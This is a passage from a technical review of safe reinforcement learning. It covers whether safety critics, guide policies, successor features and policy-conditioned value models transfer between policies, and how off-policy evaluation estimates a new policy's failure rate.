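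The two policies also conflicted. If an obstacle stood between the robot and its target, the task policy drove the robot forward and the recovery policy drove it back, sometimes endlessly, even after both had finished training. Wang and colleagues therefore gave the task policy an extra reward for proposing actions close to those of the recovery policy in risky states, and violations fell significantly. The improvement came from training the new policy to suit the old safety component, which is possible only if the new policy can still be trained.

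In *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025) question how much a safety judgement depends on the policy. They point out that driving in the wrong lane of a two-lane road is unsafe whoever is driving. Their method, SRPL, trains a "steps-to-cost" model to estimate, for each state, how likely the agent is to reach an unsafe state in one step, two steps, and so on, up to a short horizon. The researchers label the training data by counting the steps from each state in past episodes to the next unsafe state. The policy receives the model's estimates as an additional input and learns how to use them, while the model itself doesn't block any actions.

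The model learns from many of the agent's past policies rather than only the latest. On the same task, it did better than a version trained on the current policy alone. Mani and colleagues attribute the difference to broader data and to a signal that doesn't shift every time the policy changes. This counts against the strict view that a safety estimate is useful only for the policy it describes. But with some learning algorithms, they discard the records of older policies to keep experience from policies similar to the current one. The estimate is then an average over recent policies, and it still depends on which policies are included.

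To test transfer, they trained the model on PointButton1, where a simple robot has to press buttons in the right order among hazards, and moved it to PointGoal1, where the same robot has to reach a location. In one set of runs, the policy for the new task started from scratch. An agent using the old model, frozen, learned faster and came within the cost limit sooner than an agent without a steps-to-cost model. But an agent that trained its own steps-to-cost model on the new task performed better in the end, because the dangerous states in the two tasks are distributed differently. Fine-tuning the old model removed most of this disadvantage and kept the early gain in safety. In a second set of runs, they transferred the policy too. The frozen model helped again, and fine-tuning it improved both learning speed and safety.

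SRPL may tolerate a change of policy better than SQRL because it gives the danger estimate to the policy as an input, while SQRL uses it as a fixed limit on actions. If the estimate is always twice as high as it should be, a new policy can learn to discount the input, but a fixed limit would block much safe behaviour. However, SRPL sets no firm limit, and its measured benefit is larger for performance than for safety. When Mani and colleagues added its model to a standard constrained learner on PointGoal1, without any transfer, the average return rose from 6.3 to 11.6, while the cost per step fell by only about 7%.

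### Carrying over a whole policy

Another way to avoid the problem is to move the old policy itself to the new setting, so that the safety forecast is still about the policy that is acting.

Yang and colleagues train their guide policy without any goal. They reward it for the distance it covers at each step, so that it doesn't stand still, and limit its unsafe behaviour. A new "student" policy then learns the task from scratch. The student controls each episode until the first unsafe event, when the guide takes over for the rest of the episode. The student also earns extra reward for imitating the guide, and this reward shrinks as the student becomes safe.

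The researchers tested the method on three simulated navigation tasks, repeating each experiment ten times. The hardest task had eight hazards, whose positions changed every episode. Only their method and one rival stayed within the safety limit throughout training, and the rival had access to an expert already trained on the target task. Starting from a pre-trained policy and continuing to train it did not make agents safer, and they sometimes did worse. A safe policy evidently helped more as a separate supervisor than as a starting point for training.

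The guide takes over only after the first cost, which is acceptable where the limit allows a few violations per episode, but not on a ledge, where the first cost is the fall. Yang and colleagues also prove that a guide which is safe in its training environment remains safe in a new one if both environments have the same actions, the new cost limit is no stricter, and the dynamics relevant to safety are unchanged. The proof applies to the guide acting alone, so it doesn't cover positions the student may have put the robot in before the guide takes over.

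Zubia, Simão and Jansen (2025) used two types of student in *Robust Transfer of Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Agents*. One type chooses at random among good actions, while the other always chooses the same action in the same state. The second type was much more likely to get the robot into positions from which it could not recover, even when the guide intervened. They had to add a large amount of random noise to that student's actions to reduce the problem. How useful a guide is therefore depends partly on the policy it is guiding.

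Zubia and colleagues mainly studied changes in dynamics. They varied the robot's mass and friction from 0.5 to 1.5 times the original values, in 64 combinations. In the simplest environment, where the cost limit was 5, an ordinary guide reached an expected cost of 805 in the worst combination. Guides trained with random disturbances to their actions had worst-case costs of 2.3 and 3.2 at two noise levels. In the environment with the most obstacles, some noise levels helped and others raised the worst-case cost further. Zubia and colleagues warn against comparing noise levels using a single batch of guides.

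They also found that a robust guide can still be a poor teacher. One guide that stayed safe across nearly all combinations gave its student an exceptionally bad start in the worst ones. In the extreme case, a policy that does nothing is safe almost everywhere, but a student learns nothing useful from it.

The experiments in the *CRAX* benchmark continued training the same policy under new conditions, without a separate guide. In the "curriculum" runs, an agent trained under a cost limit on the easy, medium and hard levels of a task in turn. In the "transfer" runs, an agent trained on the hard level first with no cost limit, then with a limit of 25 per episode.

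| Environment | Curriculum | Transfer from a policy trained without a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Point Goal: drive to targets among hazards | No gain | No gain |
| Reacher Reach: move a two-part arm past hazards | Better performance for all methods but one | All methods but one broke the limit |
| Humanoid Height: walk under a low ceiling | Better performance | No gain |
| Walker Pathway: step between hazards | Better performance | Better performance |

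The researchers call these effects "strongly environment- and algorithm-dependent". The curriculum is the closer test of reuse because its agents carry forward something they learned under a cost limit. It helped in three of the four environments. The transfer runs carry over task skill but no safety training, so they mainly show whether an agent can learn to stay within a limit after it has learned the task.

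Further training can also erase safety that a policy already has. *SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) measured this in two small grid worlds. In Frozen Lake, a policy learned to avoid every hole on one map and was then trained on a second map with the holes in different places. Back on the first map, it still chose a safe action in 88% of the states where some action was unsafe, but only 10% of its journeys were safe. In the other world, where an agent collects apples and avoids poisoned ones, the retrained policy chose a safe action in 93% of such states, and all of its journeys were safe.

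The labels for safe and unsafe actions did not change in either world. In Frozen Lake, the policy's usual route led through the states where it made mistakes, but in the apple world it didn't. Correct judgements about single actions were therefore not enough to predict how often a policy would fail.

Anisimov and colleagues prevent the damage by calculating a range for each of the network's weights that keeps the policy safe on the old task, and keeping all later training inside those ranges. The policy mastered the second map, and all its journeys on the first remained safe. The calculation requires a complete list of the states in which some action is unsafe, so for now it is limited to small, discrete worlds.

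### Which experiments changed the policy

Several of these studies describe their components as independent of the task, which is a weaker claim than independence from the policy. The table separates changes of task from changes of policy.

| Study | Component carried over | Policy that received it | Change in the task or world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Srinivasan and colleagues | Critic, frozen | The critic's own training partner, trained further | Harder task; in one variant, more friction |
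| Wang and colleagues | Critic and recovery policy, frozen | New | Goal added |
| Mani and colleagues | Steps-to-cost model, frozen or fine-tuned | New in some runs, carried over in others | Different task, same robot |
| Yang and colleagues | Guide policy, frozen | New | Goal added |
| Zubia and colleagues | Guide policy, frozen | New | Goal added; different mass and friction |
| *CRAX* | The policy itself, trained further | The same policy | Harder level, or a new cost limit |

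Wang et al., Mani et al. and Yang et al. each gave an old component to a policy trained from scratch, and it helped every time. Those components could not have helped if their safety judgements applied to only one policy. The ledge example correctly shows that the numbers will be wrong for a new policy, but wrong numbers can still rank actions usefully or give early warning.

In every row, though, the receiving policy was still learning while the component was in place, so it could adapt to the component's errors. No experiment in the table attached an old critic to a finished policy and relied on the critic's scores unadjusted. The robots also kept the same type of body, and most of the estimates covered only the near future, when policies have had little time to diverge. Mani and colleagues concede that their model would rate the start of a long one-way track towards a danger as safe.

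A critic trained on a clumsier policy than the one it now evaluates overestimates the danger, which reduces performance. Training on a more careful policy makes it underestimate the danger, as with the robot that slipped on 8% of its steps and passed every check. Engineers who reuse a skilled agent's critic on a less skilled agent therefore need other evidence of how often the new agent fails, from supervised trials, old records or a value model that takes the policy as an input.

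## The view that separation works for hazards named in advance

A delivery robot can follow either of two policies in a warehouse where oil has leaked onto parts of the floor. On an average run, policy A makes 10 units of progress and touches oil 4 times. Policy B avoids more of the oil, so it makes only 7 units but touches oil once. If each contact is as bad as losing half a unit of progress, A is worth 10 − 0.5 × 4 = 8 and B is worth 7 − 0.5 × 1 = 6.5. Then the robot starts to carry glassware, and each contact becomes as bad as losing 2 units. A is now worth 10 − 2 × 4 = 2 and B is worth 7 − 2 × 1 = 5, so the robot should switch to B.

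The designer can work this out without running either policy again, because the new penalty doesn't change how often each policy touches oil. The third view of reuse generalises from cases like this one. A policy's value depends on how much of each thing the policy will encounter and what each encounter is worth. The first is specific to one policy, as an ordinary safety critic is, but the designer can change the second at will. But this works only because somebody decided to count contacts with oil before the penalty changed.

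### Successor features

Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, turned the idea into a general method. They describe each step by a list of numbers φ, called features, and assume that the reward is a weighted sum of them:

$$r(s,a,s') = \phi(s,a,s')^{\top} w$$

For the robot, φ has two entries: the progress made in this step, and a 1 if the robot touches oil. The weights w are (1, −0.5) before the glassware arrives and (1, −2) afterwards. Putting this reward into the definition of a policy's value gives

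$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\phi_t^{\top} w\Big] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\phi_t\Big]^{\top} w = \psi^{\pi}(s,a)^{\top} w$$

where every expectation starts from state s and action a. The weights are the same at every step, so they can move outside the sum. What remains inside, ψ, is the list of expected future totals of the features. These totals are the successor features of policy π, and with no discounting they are (10, 4) for A and (7, 1) for B.

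An agent can learn the totals in the same way as a critic, from one step to the next:

$$\psi^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[\phi(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\psi^{\pi}(s',\pi(s'))\big]$$

The second entry of ψ is a safety critic that counts each contact as 1, and it depends on the policy as much as any other safety critic does. Successor features have an advantage over a critic that learned progress and contacts as one combined score, because that critic has the old weight on contacts built in and would need retraining when the weight changes. With successor features, the agent only needs the new w. If nobody supplies it, the agent can estimate it by ordinary regression from a sample of steps and their rewards.

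Barreto and colleagues point out that the assumption about rewards is not restrictive in itself, since a designer could make the reward one of the features. But the stored totals would then fit only that reward. Reuse requires a short list of features that many tasks share.

### Choosing among stored policies

When the price changes, the robot does not have to follow one stored policy for the whole run. In each state it can compare all the actions under all the stored policies and take the one with the highest value:

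$$\pi(s) \in \arg\max_{a}\,\max_{i}\; \psi^{\pi_i}(s,a)^{\top} w$$

Barreto and colleagues call this generalised policy improvement. Suppose all the oil is in the first half of the route. A collects totals of (5, 4) in the first half and (5, 0) in the second, while B collects (4, 1) and then (3, 0). With an oil penalty of 2, B is worth more at the start, so the robot follows B. Halfway along, A is worth 5 for the rest of the route and B is worth 3, so the robot switches to A. It ends with totals of (9, 1), worth 7, which is more than either policy alone.

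The first theorem in the paper generalises this result. If the stored values are exact, the combined policy is at least as good as the best stored policy from every state. If they are wrong by up to ε, it can be worse by at most 2ε/(1 − γ).

The theorem covers only the weighted total, so the number of contacts can rise. Suppose two other policies, C and D, each touch oil 4 times. C earns a reward of 5 with 4 contacts in the first half, then 3 with no contacts in the second. D earns 1 with no contacts, then 6 with 4 contacts. With a penalty of 0.5 per contact, C is worth 6 from the start and D is worth 5, so the robot follows C first. At the halfway point D is worth 4 and C is worth 3, so the robot switches to D. Its final score is 7, higher than either policy alone, but it has touched oil 8 times. If an engineer had approved both policies under a limit of 4 contacts, the robot would now break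 that limit.

A second theorem compares the combined policy with the best possible policy for the new weights. It assumes that each stored policy is optimal for its own weights w_j:

$$Q^{*}(s,a) - Q^{\pi}(s,a) \;\le\; \frac{2}{1-\gamma}\Big(\phi_{\max}\,\min_{j}\lVert w - w_j\rVert + \epsilon\Big)$$

Here φ_max is the largest size the feature list can have in one step. The loss is small if the agent has already solved a task with similar weights. For example, suppose a library holds the best policies for prices of 1, 2 and 3, and the new price is 2.2. With exact values, γ = 0.9 and φ_max = 1, the loss is at most 20 × 0.2 = 4, and no policy can score more than about 24. For a new price of 10, the bound is 140, which is too large to be useful. A designer who expects prices to vary can therefore train policies across the likely range in advance.

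Barreto and colleagues tested the method in a simulated building with four rooms, where an agent collects objects of three classes on its way to a goal. Every 20,000 steps they drew a new reward between −1 and 1 for each class, so an object worth collecting in one task could be worth avoiding in the next. Over 250 tasks, the method's average return was more than double that of a method that reuses old policies without successor features. Agents that learned their own features from the first 20 tasks also did well. In a second test, a simulated two-joint arm trained on four of 12 possible targets, and its performance on the other eight also improved.

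These are good results for changing rewards. However, the agents kept learning during each four-room task, and hitting a "bad" object only lowered the score, with no limit on how many the agent could hit.

### When the stored totals are not enough

If a crate breaks and leaves broken glass on the warehouse floor, no choice of weights can penalize the glass. The totals for A and B count only progress and oil, so the values of the two policies stay the same however much glass lies on their routes. The designer has to add a feature for glass and learn its totals for every stored policy. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (Barreto, Borsa and colleagues, 2018) extends the guarantees to rewards that are not weighted sums of a fixed set of features. The extension is of limited help with a severe new hazard, because none of the stored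 policies has learned to avoid it.

Naming a hazard in advance is not enough if the feature that records it is too coarse. The robot's feature counts a slow brush with the edge of a puddle and a skid at full speed as one contact each. The totals, like the limit d, are averages, so they can hide a rare but very bad run.

Each new policy needs its own totals. *Advantages and Limitations of using Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Lehnert et al., 2017) describes successor features as a representation of states under a given policy, so the totals for A and B don't give the robot's contacts under a third policy. The method therefore separates hazards from their penalties, but its forecast still depends on the policy.

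Changed dynamics make the old totals wrong as well. On a wet floor, policy A may skid into oil that it used to pass. *Robust Successor Features* (Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues, 2026) extends the second theorem to this case, adding two terms to the bound. The first is small if at least one stored policy comes from dynamics close to the new ones, but the second is small only if all of them do, because any stored policy can determine the next action. A policy whose totals come from a dry floor and are impossible to achieve on a wet one may look best in every state, and the robot will then follow it. An engineer may therefore do better to remove doubtful policies from the library than to keep them as extra options.

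The guarantee is also very sensitive to changes in the probabilities of the next state. With γ = 0.9, it becomes empty once the differences between the old and new probabilities add up to about 0.01. Performance in the experiments was much better than this worst case.

Nikulski and colleagues compared their method with an ordinary form of successor features on a three-by-four grid, where an agent moves in its chosen direction with probability p and otherwise slips sideways. They trained both methods on the same four combinations of p and a penalty per step, then tested them on 620 combinations, supplying the true values of p and the penalty. Only their method can take p as an input. Its average error in predicted value was 0.063, compared with 0.131 for the ordinary method, and it chose the best action in 93.6% of states, compared with 86.7%.

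A third version, trained with only one penalty, had the largest error, 0.263, yet it chose the best action in 91.3% of states. As with the reused critics in the previous section, inaccurate estimates can still rank actions well. Checking a limit on contacts, however, requires the estimates themselves to be accurate.

Finally, there may be no stored policy that is safe enough. If the robot may touch oil at most 0.5 times per run on average, both A and B exceed the limit. Even a very high penalty for touching oil only makes the robot choose B, which still touches it once per run. *LEVER* (Vitenko, Ibrahim and Amer-Yahia, 2026) reports a similar restriction when policies for new tasks are built from a fixed library without further interaction with the environment. In small grid worlds without randomness, these policies could match ones trained from scratch if the library contained the necessary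 moves. No way of combining policies could supply a missing move, and performance also fell when a task required planning many steps ahead.

### Finding the price from a limit

A designer often knows how many contacts are acceptable but not what each one is worth. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Safety-Constrained Policy Transfer with Successor Features*, adapted the method to the constrained problem, in which λ is the price of violating the limit. They give each task one set of weights for reward, w_r, and another for safety. In terms of costs, with weights w_c, the robot then chooses

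$$\pi(s) \in \arg\max_{a}\,\max_{i}\;\big\{\psi^{\pi_i}(s,a)^{\top} w_r - \lambda\,\psi^{\pi_i}(s,a)^{\top} w_c\big\}$$

Normally λ comes from training on the new task, which reuse is meant to avoid. Feng and colleagues instead estimate it from the stored policies. Their algorithm starts at λ = 0, finds the stored policy with the highest combined score, and adjusts λ in the usual way, according to whether that policy exceeds the limit. It then repeats the process, changing λ by less each time.

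Suppose the robot's limit is 2 contacts per run. When the penalty per contact, λ, is below 1, policy A scores higher, and the algorithm raises λ because A's 4 contacts exceed the limit. When λ is above 1, policy B scores higher, and the algorithm lowers λ because B makes only 1 contact. λ therefore settles at 1. The robot could then use A for a third of its runs and B for the rest, averaging exactly 2 contacts and 8 units of progress per run.

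Feng and colleagues prove that the estimate converges if some mixture of the stored policies meets the limit. With a limit of 0.5, no mixture does, so λ grows without bound. The engineer can at least tell from this that the library is inadequate.

The mixture is only used to find λ, the weight on safety. The robot takes the best single action in each state, so its average can exceed 2 contacts. The paper's main bound also applies to the combined score of reward and safety weighted by λ. The bound grows with the error in λ and multiplies any error in the stored totals by 1 + λ. These errors matter most when safety is most important, because a strict limit usually needs a large λ.

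The experiments used three simulated settings, each repeated ten times:

| Setting | Tasks | Steps per task | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four rooms, with objects to collect | 128 | 20,000 | Traps |
| Arm with two joints | 4 for training, 8 for testing | 100,000 (training tasks) | Six circular areas |
| Robot that presses buttons and reaches a goal | 4 | 200,000 | Two traps, one with a button inside |

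Across the three, the method generally had the fewest failures of the transfer methods, and its rewards rose from task to task. One competing method subtracted the cost from the reward with a fixed weight. Another avoided policies whose returns varied a lot, so it also avoided uncertain rewards. Two methods without transfer did poorly because each task allowed too few steps; one of them needed about 350,000 to learn a safe policy for the arm, more than three times the limit.

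Fixing λ at 0 or 1 in the four rooms caused more failures than estimating it. Re-estimating it less often also caused more failures, though fewer than either fixed value. This supports the idea that λ has to fit the new task even when the hazard is the same.

In a further test, the researchers started each task from the previous task's successor features and estimated λ as usual, but did not choose among several stored policies. Failures stayed at a similar level, but rewards fell. Choosing among stored policies therefore seems to have improved task performance more than safety.

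In the second, they ended all random exploration after task 64, and failures almost stopped. Before that, the agent took a random action 12% of the time, and penalizing hazards cannot make a random action safe. A separate safety filter could have blocked some of those actions.

In these experiments, the goals and rewards changed but the hazards stayed in place. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations*, Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler (2026) moved the hazards. Their agent walks through a simulated maze and incurs a cost of 1 for each step in a forbidden area, up to a limit of 5 per episode. Its features describe positions and actions, and a separate set of weights converts them into costs. After a hazard moves, the agent can refit these weights and keep its stored feature totals.

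They trained the agent with a diamond-shaped forbidden area and then replaced it with a large square. Refitting only the reward and cost weights was enough to redirect the agent around the square. In a harder test, they inverted the diamond, which swapped most of the safe and forbidden ground. The agent still found a way through, but further training of the whole model sometimes made the agent worse. The researchers suspect that the old limit had kept the agent out of the areas it now needed, so it had no good features for them. Training the features beforehand on random positions from the whole maze helped. A safe agent's experience can evidently be a poor basis for reuse because it leaves out the areas the agent avoided.

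Keeping costs separate did not always improve results, even before any transfer. Girstl and colleagues counted how often an agent reached the goal within the cost limit during 500,000 steps. In a maze with one room, their method averaged 3,807 safe arrivals, against 8,139 for a similar learner with a single network for the combined score. Their method did better with two rooms, averaging 2,147 against 469, and with three, averaging 645 against 3. They tuned their own method more carefully than most of the others, and they say their method is hard to scale to complex environments, where costs are rarely a simple weighted sum of features.

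### A value model that takes the policy as an input

Stored totals have to be relearned for each new policy. An alternative is to train one predictor on many policies and give it a description of the new policy as input. *V0* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) did this for language models.

In reinforcement learning, the critic that predicts a language model's results, which Zhang and colleagues call a value model, goes out of date as the language model improves, so developers have to keep training both. V0 instead receives a short record of what the language model has recently done. The record consists of 256 earlier prompts, each marked 1 if the model solved it and 0 if it did not. V0's prediction for a new prompt x is

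$$V_0(x, C_{\pi}) \approx P\big(\text{success} \mid x, C_{\pi}\big)$$

where C_π is the record of policy π. When the policy changes, the user replaces the record and leaves the weights of V0 as they are.

V0 has three parts. An existing embedding model converts each prompt into a list of 1,024 numbers that represent its meaning. A small adapter extracts the features most useful for predicting success. The third part, TabPFN, is an existing model that makes predictions from small tables. It treats the 256 past prompts as rows with known results and the new prompt as a row with the result missing. Zhang and colleagues trained only the adapter.

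They found that when a record contains mostly successes, such a predictor can learn to forecast success on every prompt without using the prompt. They therefore added a training objective that compares two prompts under the same record, one solved and one not. A general bonus for strong models raises both scores equally and cancels out, so the predictor has to learn which prompts are hard for the particular model.

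The training data came from three language models learning mathematics, with about 247 saved versions of each. Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy with AUC, here the probability that a prompt the model usually solves gets a higher score than one it usually fails. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. The ranges below cover the three models.

| Value model | AUC, standard test | AUC, prompts absent from all training |
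|---|---|---|
| V0 | 0.88–0.91 | 0.69–0.71 |
| Trained continuously beside the language model | 0.83–0.90 | 0.51–0.56 |
| Retrained from scratch at every step | 0.70–0.76 | Not reported |

In the standard test, V0, which never updates its weights, did better than a value model retrained from scratch for each version of the policy. But that test includes prompts that V0 may have been given earlier in training, with results from other versions. The retrained model probably had no such advantage, because its score did not rise when prompts were repeated. On entirely new prompts, V0's scores are close to the retrained model's scores in the standard test. V0 therefore seems to roughly match retraining, with much less compute.

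V0 can also distinguish between policies, which bears more directly on reuse across them. In 80% to 90% of cases, it correctly picked which of two versions of a language model was more likely to succeed on a new prompt. Its accuracy also remained stable when the researchers moved it between weaker and stronger models, and from mathematics to general science questions. A follow-up, *V0.5* (2026), combines V0's predictions with small numbers of new answers during training, and reports steadier updates than a standard method.

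These results all concern task success, and V0 has not been tested on harm. Serious harm is usually much rarer than a wrong answer to a mathematics problem. If a model writes something dangerous in response to one prompt in 1,000, a random record of 256 prompts will contain no such case about 77% of the time. It will then look the same as the record of a perfectly safe model. Developers could fill the record with prompts chosen to provoke harm, but they would have to know which kinds of harm to provoke.

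V0 also makes its prediction before the model has written anything. For an agent that runs commands over many steps, users would want a new forecast after each step, but Zhang and colleagues leave forecasting partway through an answer to future work. V0 removes the need to learn a new set of totals for every policy, but it still needs results from the new policy, and someone has to decide in advance which outcome to record.

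### Five questions that divide the three views

The three views imply different answers to five questions. The first is whether records of one policy can show that another policy is safe before anyone runs it. The second is whether a limit inferred from one agent's behaviour, such as the distance a careful driver keeps from other cars, also holds for a different agent. The other three mainly concern language models: whether a reward model still works after training has changed the model it scores, whether developers can copy safety training between models as weights or activations (the numbers a network computes as it runs), and whether one separate model can check and correct many others.

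## Can one policy's records show whether another is safe?

Off-policy evaluation uses records made by one policy to estimate how another would perform, so it can estimate how often a new agent would fail before anyone runs it. An engineer who moves a safety critic or filter to a new agent needs such an estimate, because at first all the records come from other agents. Jiang and Li (2015) note in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* that trying the new policy directly can be expensive, risky, unethical or illegal.

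*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, recommends off-policy evaluation as a check before deployment. It adds that evaluating a given policy is easier than finding the best one, because the records only have to cover what that policy would do.

### Importance sampling

Suppose a robot took 1,000 recorded steps along the ledge, 900 careful and 100 hurried. It slipped on 9 of the careful steps and 20 of the hurried ones, or 2.9% overall. A new policy will hurry on half of its steps. Hurried steps make up 10% of the records, so each one should count 0.5/0.1 = 5 times. Careful steps make up 90%, so each one should count 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 times. The estimated slip rate for the new policy is therefore (9 × 0.56 + 20 × 5)/1,000, or 10.5%.

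Statisticians call this reweighting importance sampling. To apply it to a whole run τ of T steps, start with the probability that a policy π produces that run:

$$p_{\pi}(\tau) = P(s_1)\prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(a_t\mid s_t)\,P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$$

The weight of the run is its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. The starting state and the dynamics contribute the same factors to both, so they cancel:

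$$w(\tau) = \frac{p_{\text{new}}(\tau)}{p_{\text{old}}(\tau)} = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

If C(τ) is the total cost of the run, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[C] = \sum_{\tau} p_{\text{new}}(\tau)\,C(\tau) = \sum_{\tau} p_{\text{old}}(\tau)\,w(\tau)\,C(\tau) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[w\,C]$$

The average of w × C over the old runs is therefore correct on average. The engineer doesn't need to know the dynamics, but they must be the same for both policies. If the new robot has a different body or walks on a wetter ledge, the factors don't cancel and the weights don't correct for the change. The engineer also has to know how likely the old policy was to take each action, and the old policy must sometimes have taken every action the new one might take.

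Even when these conditions hold, the method can fail badly on long runs. Suppose the old policy chose between two actions at random and the new one always picks a particular action. Over 20 steps, only one recorded run in 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 matches the new policy throughout. That run gets a weight of 1,048,576, and all the others get 0.

With 100,000 records, the chance that at least one run matches is 9%. If none does, the estimated failure rate is zero, however dangerous the new policy is. If exactly one matches and it ended in failure, the estimate is 1,048,576/100,000, or about 10.5, even though a probability cannot exceed 1. The estimate is correct on average only because rare, very large overestimates balance the many zeros.

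Two refinements help somewhat. Dividing by the sum of the weights, instead of the number of runs, keeps the estimate within the range of possible values but introduces some bias. Weighting each step's cost only by the actions up to that step removes some variation, since later actions can't affect that cost. Jiang and Li call the combination the most practical version of importance sampling, but neither change can make up for a lack of matching runs.

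Weights can grow large even when two policies are very similar. If a new language model gives each token of a 1,000-token answer 1.01 times the probability that the old model did, the weight of the whole answer is 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000.

### Rare failures

Serious harm may be too rare to measure even with records of the new policy itself. If a policy fails in a fraction p of runs, the probability of n clean runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Ruling out a failure rate above 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence requires this probability to be below 0.05 at p = 0.0001, which takes about 30,000 clean runs.

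Ruling out a given failure rate generally takes more clean runs when the records come from another policy. If W is the largest weight any run can have, each failing run is at most W times as likely under the new policy as under the old one, so the new failure rate is at most W times the old rate. Ruling out the same rate of 1 in 10,000 then takes 30,000 × W clean runs of the old policy.

If the new policy is never more than 1.1 times as likely as the old one to take any action, W over 20 steps is 1.1²⁰, or about 6.7, and about 200,000 clean runs are enough. In the example with two actions, W is 1,048,576 and about 31 billion clean runs are needed.

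### From an estimate to a guarantee

An importance-sampling estimate can be far off, so an engineer needs to know how much to trust it. *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) showed how to calculate a lower limit on the new policy's expected reward at a chosen confidence level, such as 95%.

One experiment tested several formulas on a simplified version of "mountain car", a standard test problem, using 100,000 recorded runs of 20 steps. The total reward of a run lay between 0 and 1, and the average after weighting was 0.191. In principle a single weighted reward could have reached about 2.5 billion, although the largest in the data was 316. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard formula that depends on the largest possible value, gave a lower limit of −5,831,000, which is true but useless because the reward can't be negative.

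The paper's own formula gave a lower limit of 0.154. It caps every weighted reward at a threshold, and the best threshold for these data was around 100. Capping cannot raise the average, so a lower limit on the capped average is also a lower limit on the true one.

Capping is dangerous when estimating costs, because it can make the estimate too low, and safety requires an upper limit. Thomas and colleagues prove that the weighted average also tends to be too low if the new policy takes actions that the old one never took. An estimate that is too low makes the new policy look worse than it is if it measures reward, but safer than it is if it measures cost. One remedy is to give each run a reward of 1 if it stays safe and 0 if it doesn't, and to calculate a lower limit on that reward. Anything missing from the records then counts as a failure.

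A second test used a simulator built from the data of a large company's website, where a policy chose which type of advertisement to show. The new policy raised the average number of clicks per 20 choices from 0.0765 to 0.086. The researchers needed 2 million recorded runs to establish with 95% confidence that the new policy was better at all. The site had hundreds of thousands of visitors a day, so it could gather that many records quickly. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) concludes that the method needs too much data for fields such as robotics.

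### Estimators that rely on more structure

An alternative that needs no weights is to fit a critic to the old records with the usual update, except that the new policy chooses the next action in the target. The critic can combine the first step of one recorded run with the second step of another, so no single run has to match the new policy throughout, and the mixed data need not include any runs from that policy. In the example with two actions, half of the recorded steps are usable at each stage.

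This method assumes that only the present state and action affect what comes next (the Markov assumption) and that the chosen type of function can represent the true values. If the function can't represent them, the estimate is biased. Jiang and Li warn that one generally can't determine the size of this bias from the data, which undermines confidence in the estimate.

Their own method, the doubly robust estimator, combines a fitted critic with importance weights. Let ρₜ be the ratio of the two policies' probabilities for the action at step t, let Q̂ be the critic's prediction for a particular action, and let V̂ be its average prediction under the new policy. Working backwards through each recorded run, the estimator calculates

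$$V_{\text{DR}}(t) = \hat{V}(s_t) + \rho_t\big(c_t + \gamma V_{\text{DR}}(t+1) - \hat{Q}(s_t,a_t)\big)$$

The first term is the critic's prediction, and the second corrects that prediction using what happened. If the action probabilities are known and the critic was fitted on separate data, the estimate is correct on average even when the critic is wrong. A good critic also makes the estimate vary less, because the weights then multiply smaller corrections.

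Even a good critic can't predict chance events. If it correctly gives a step a 1% risk of a fall and the robot falls, the prediction is off by 0.99, and the estimator multiplies this error by the weights. The doubly robust estimator may therefore help less with rare accidents than with ordinary rewards. Jiang and Li found it much more accurate than importance sampling on benchmark problems. Thomas and Brunskill, in *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, extended it and often reduced the mean squared error by further orders of magnitude.

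Another approach compares how often the two policies visit each state, instead of comparing whole runs. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Breaking the Curse of Horizon*, write the average cost per step as

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}\left[\frac{d_{\text{new}}(s)}{d_{\text{old}}(s)}\cdot\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid s)}\;c(s,a)\right]$$

where d(s) is the share of time that a policy spends in state s. They illustrate the advantage with states arranged in a circle. Suppose the old policy moves clockwise 90% of the time and the new one moves anticlockwise 90% of the time. Each step multiplies the weight of a run by 9 or by 1/9, so after 20 steps the weight can be as large as 9²⁰. But both policies spend equal time in every state, so the first ratio in the formula is always 1, and the weight of a single step is 9 or 1/9 however long the run is.

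The engineer usually has to learn the ratio of state visits from the records. In the long run, a policy enters each state as often as it leaves it, so Liu and colleagues search for the ratios that make the reweighted records balance in this way. Their method also relies on the Markov assumption and requires the old policy to have visited every state.

### Coverage and missing actions

All these methods need coverage, meaning that the records include the situations and actions the new policy would produce. *On Minimax Optimal Offline Policy Evaluation* (Li, Munos and Szepesvári, 2014) proves a lower limit on the error of every possible estimator. The simplest case is a single decision. Suppose the new policy always takes an action that the old one took 1% of the time. With 100 records, there is a 37% chance that the action never appears, and the theorem then implies a typical error of at least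 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The proof uses two hypothetical worlds that differ only in the results of the missing action. The records are the same in both worlds, so any estimator gives the same answer in both and must be wrong in at least one. For example, if an assistant can't send email, we can't use its records to predict how it would use email without assumptions that connect email to its other actions.

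Li and colleagues also found that averaging the recorded results of each action can be much more accurate than importance sampling, despite a slight bias. With a short list of actions, an engineer can see which ones have no records. The number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with their length, so listing them all is impractical for long runs.

### Two lower bounds for long runs

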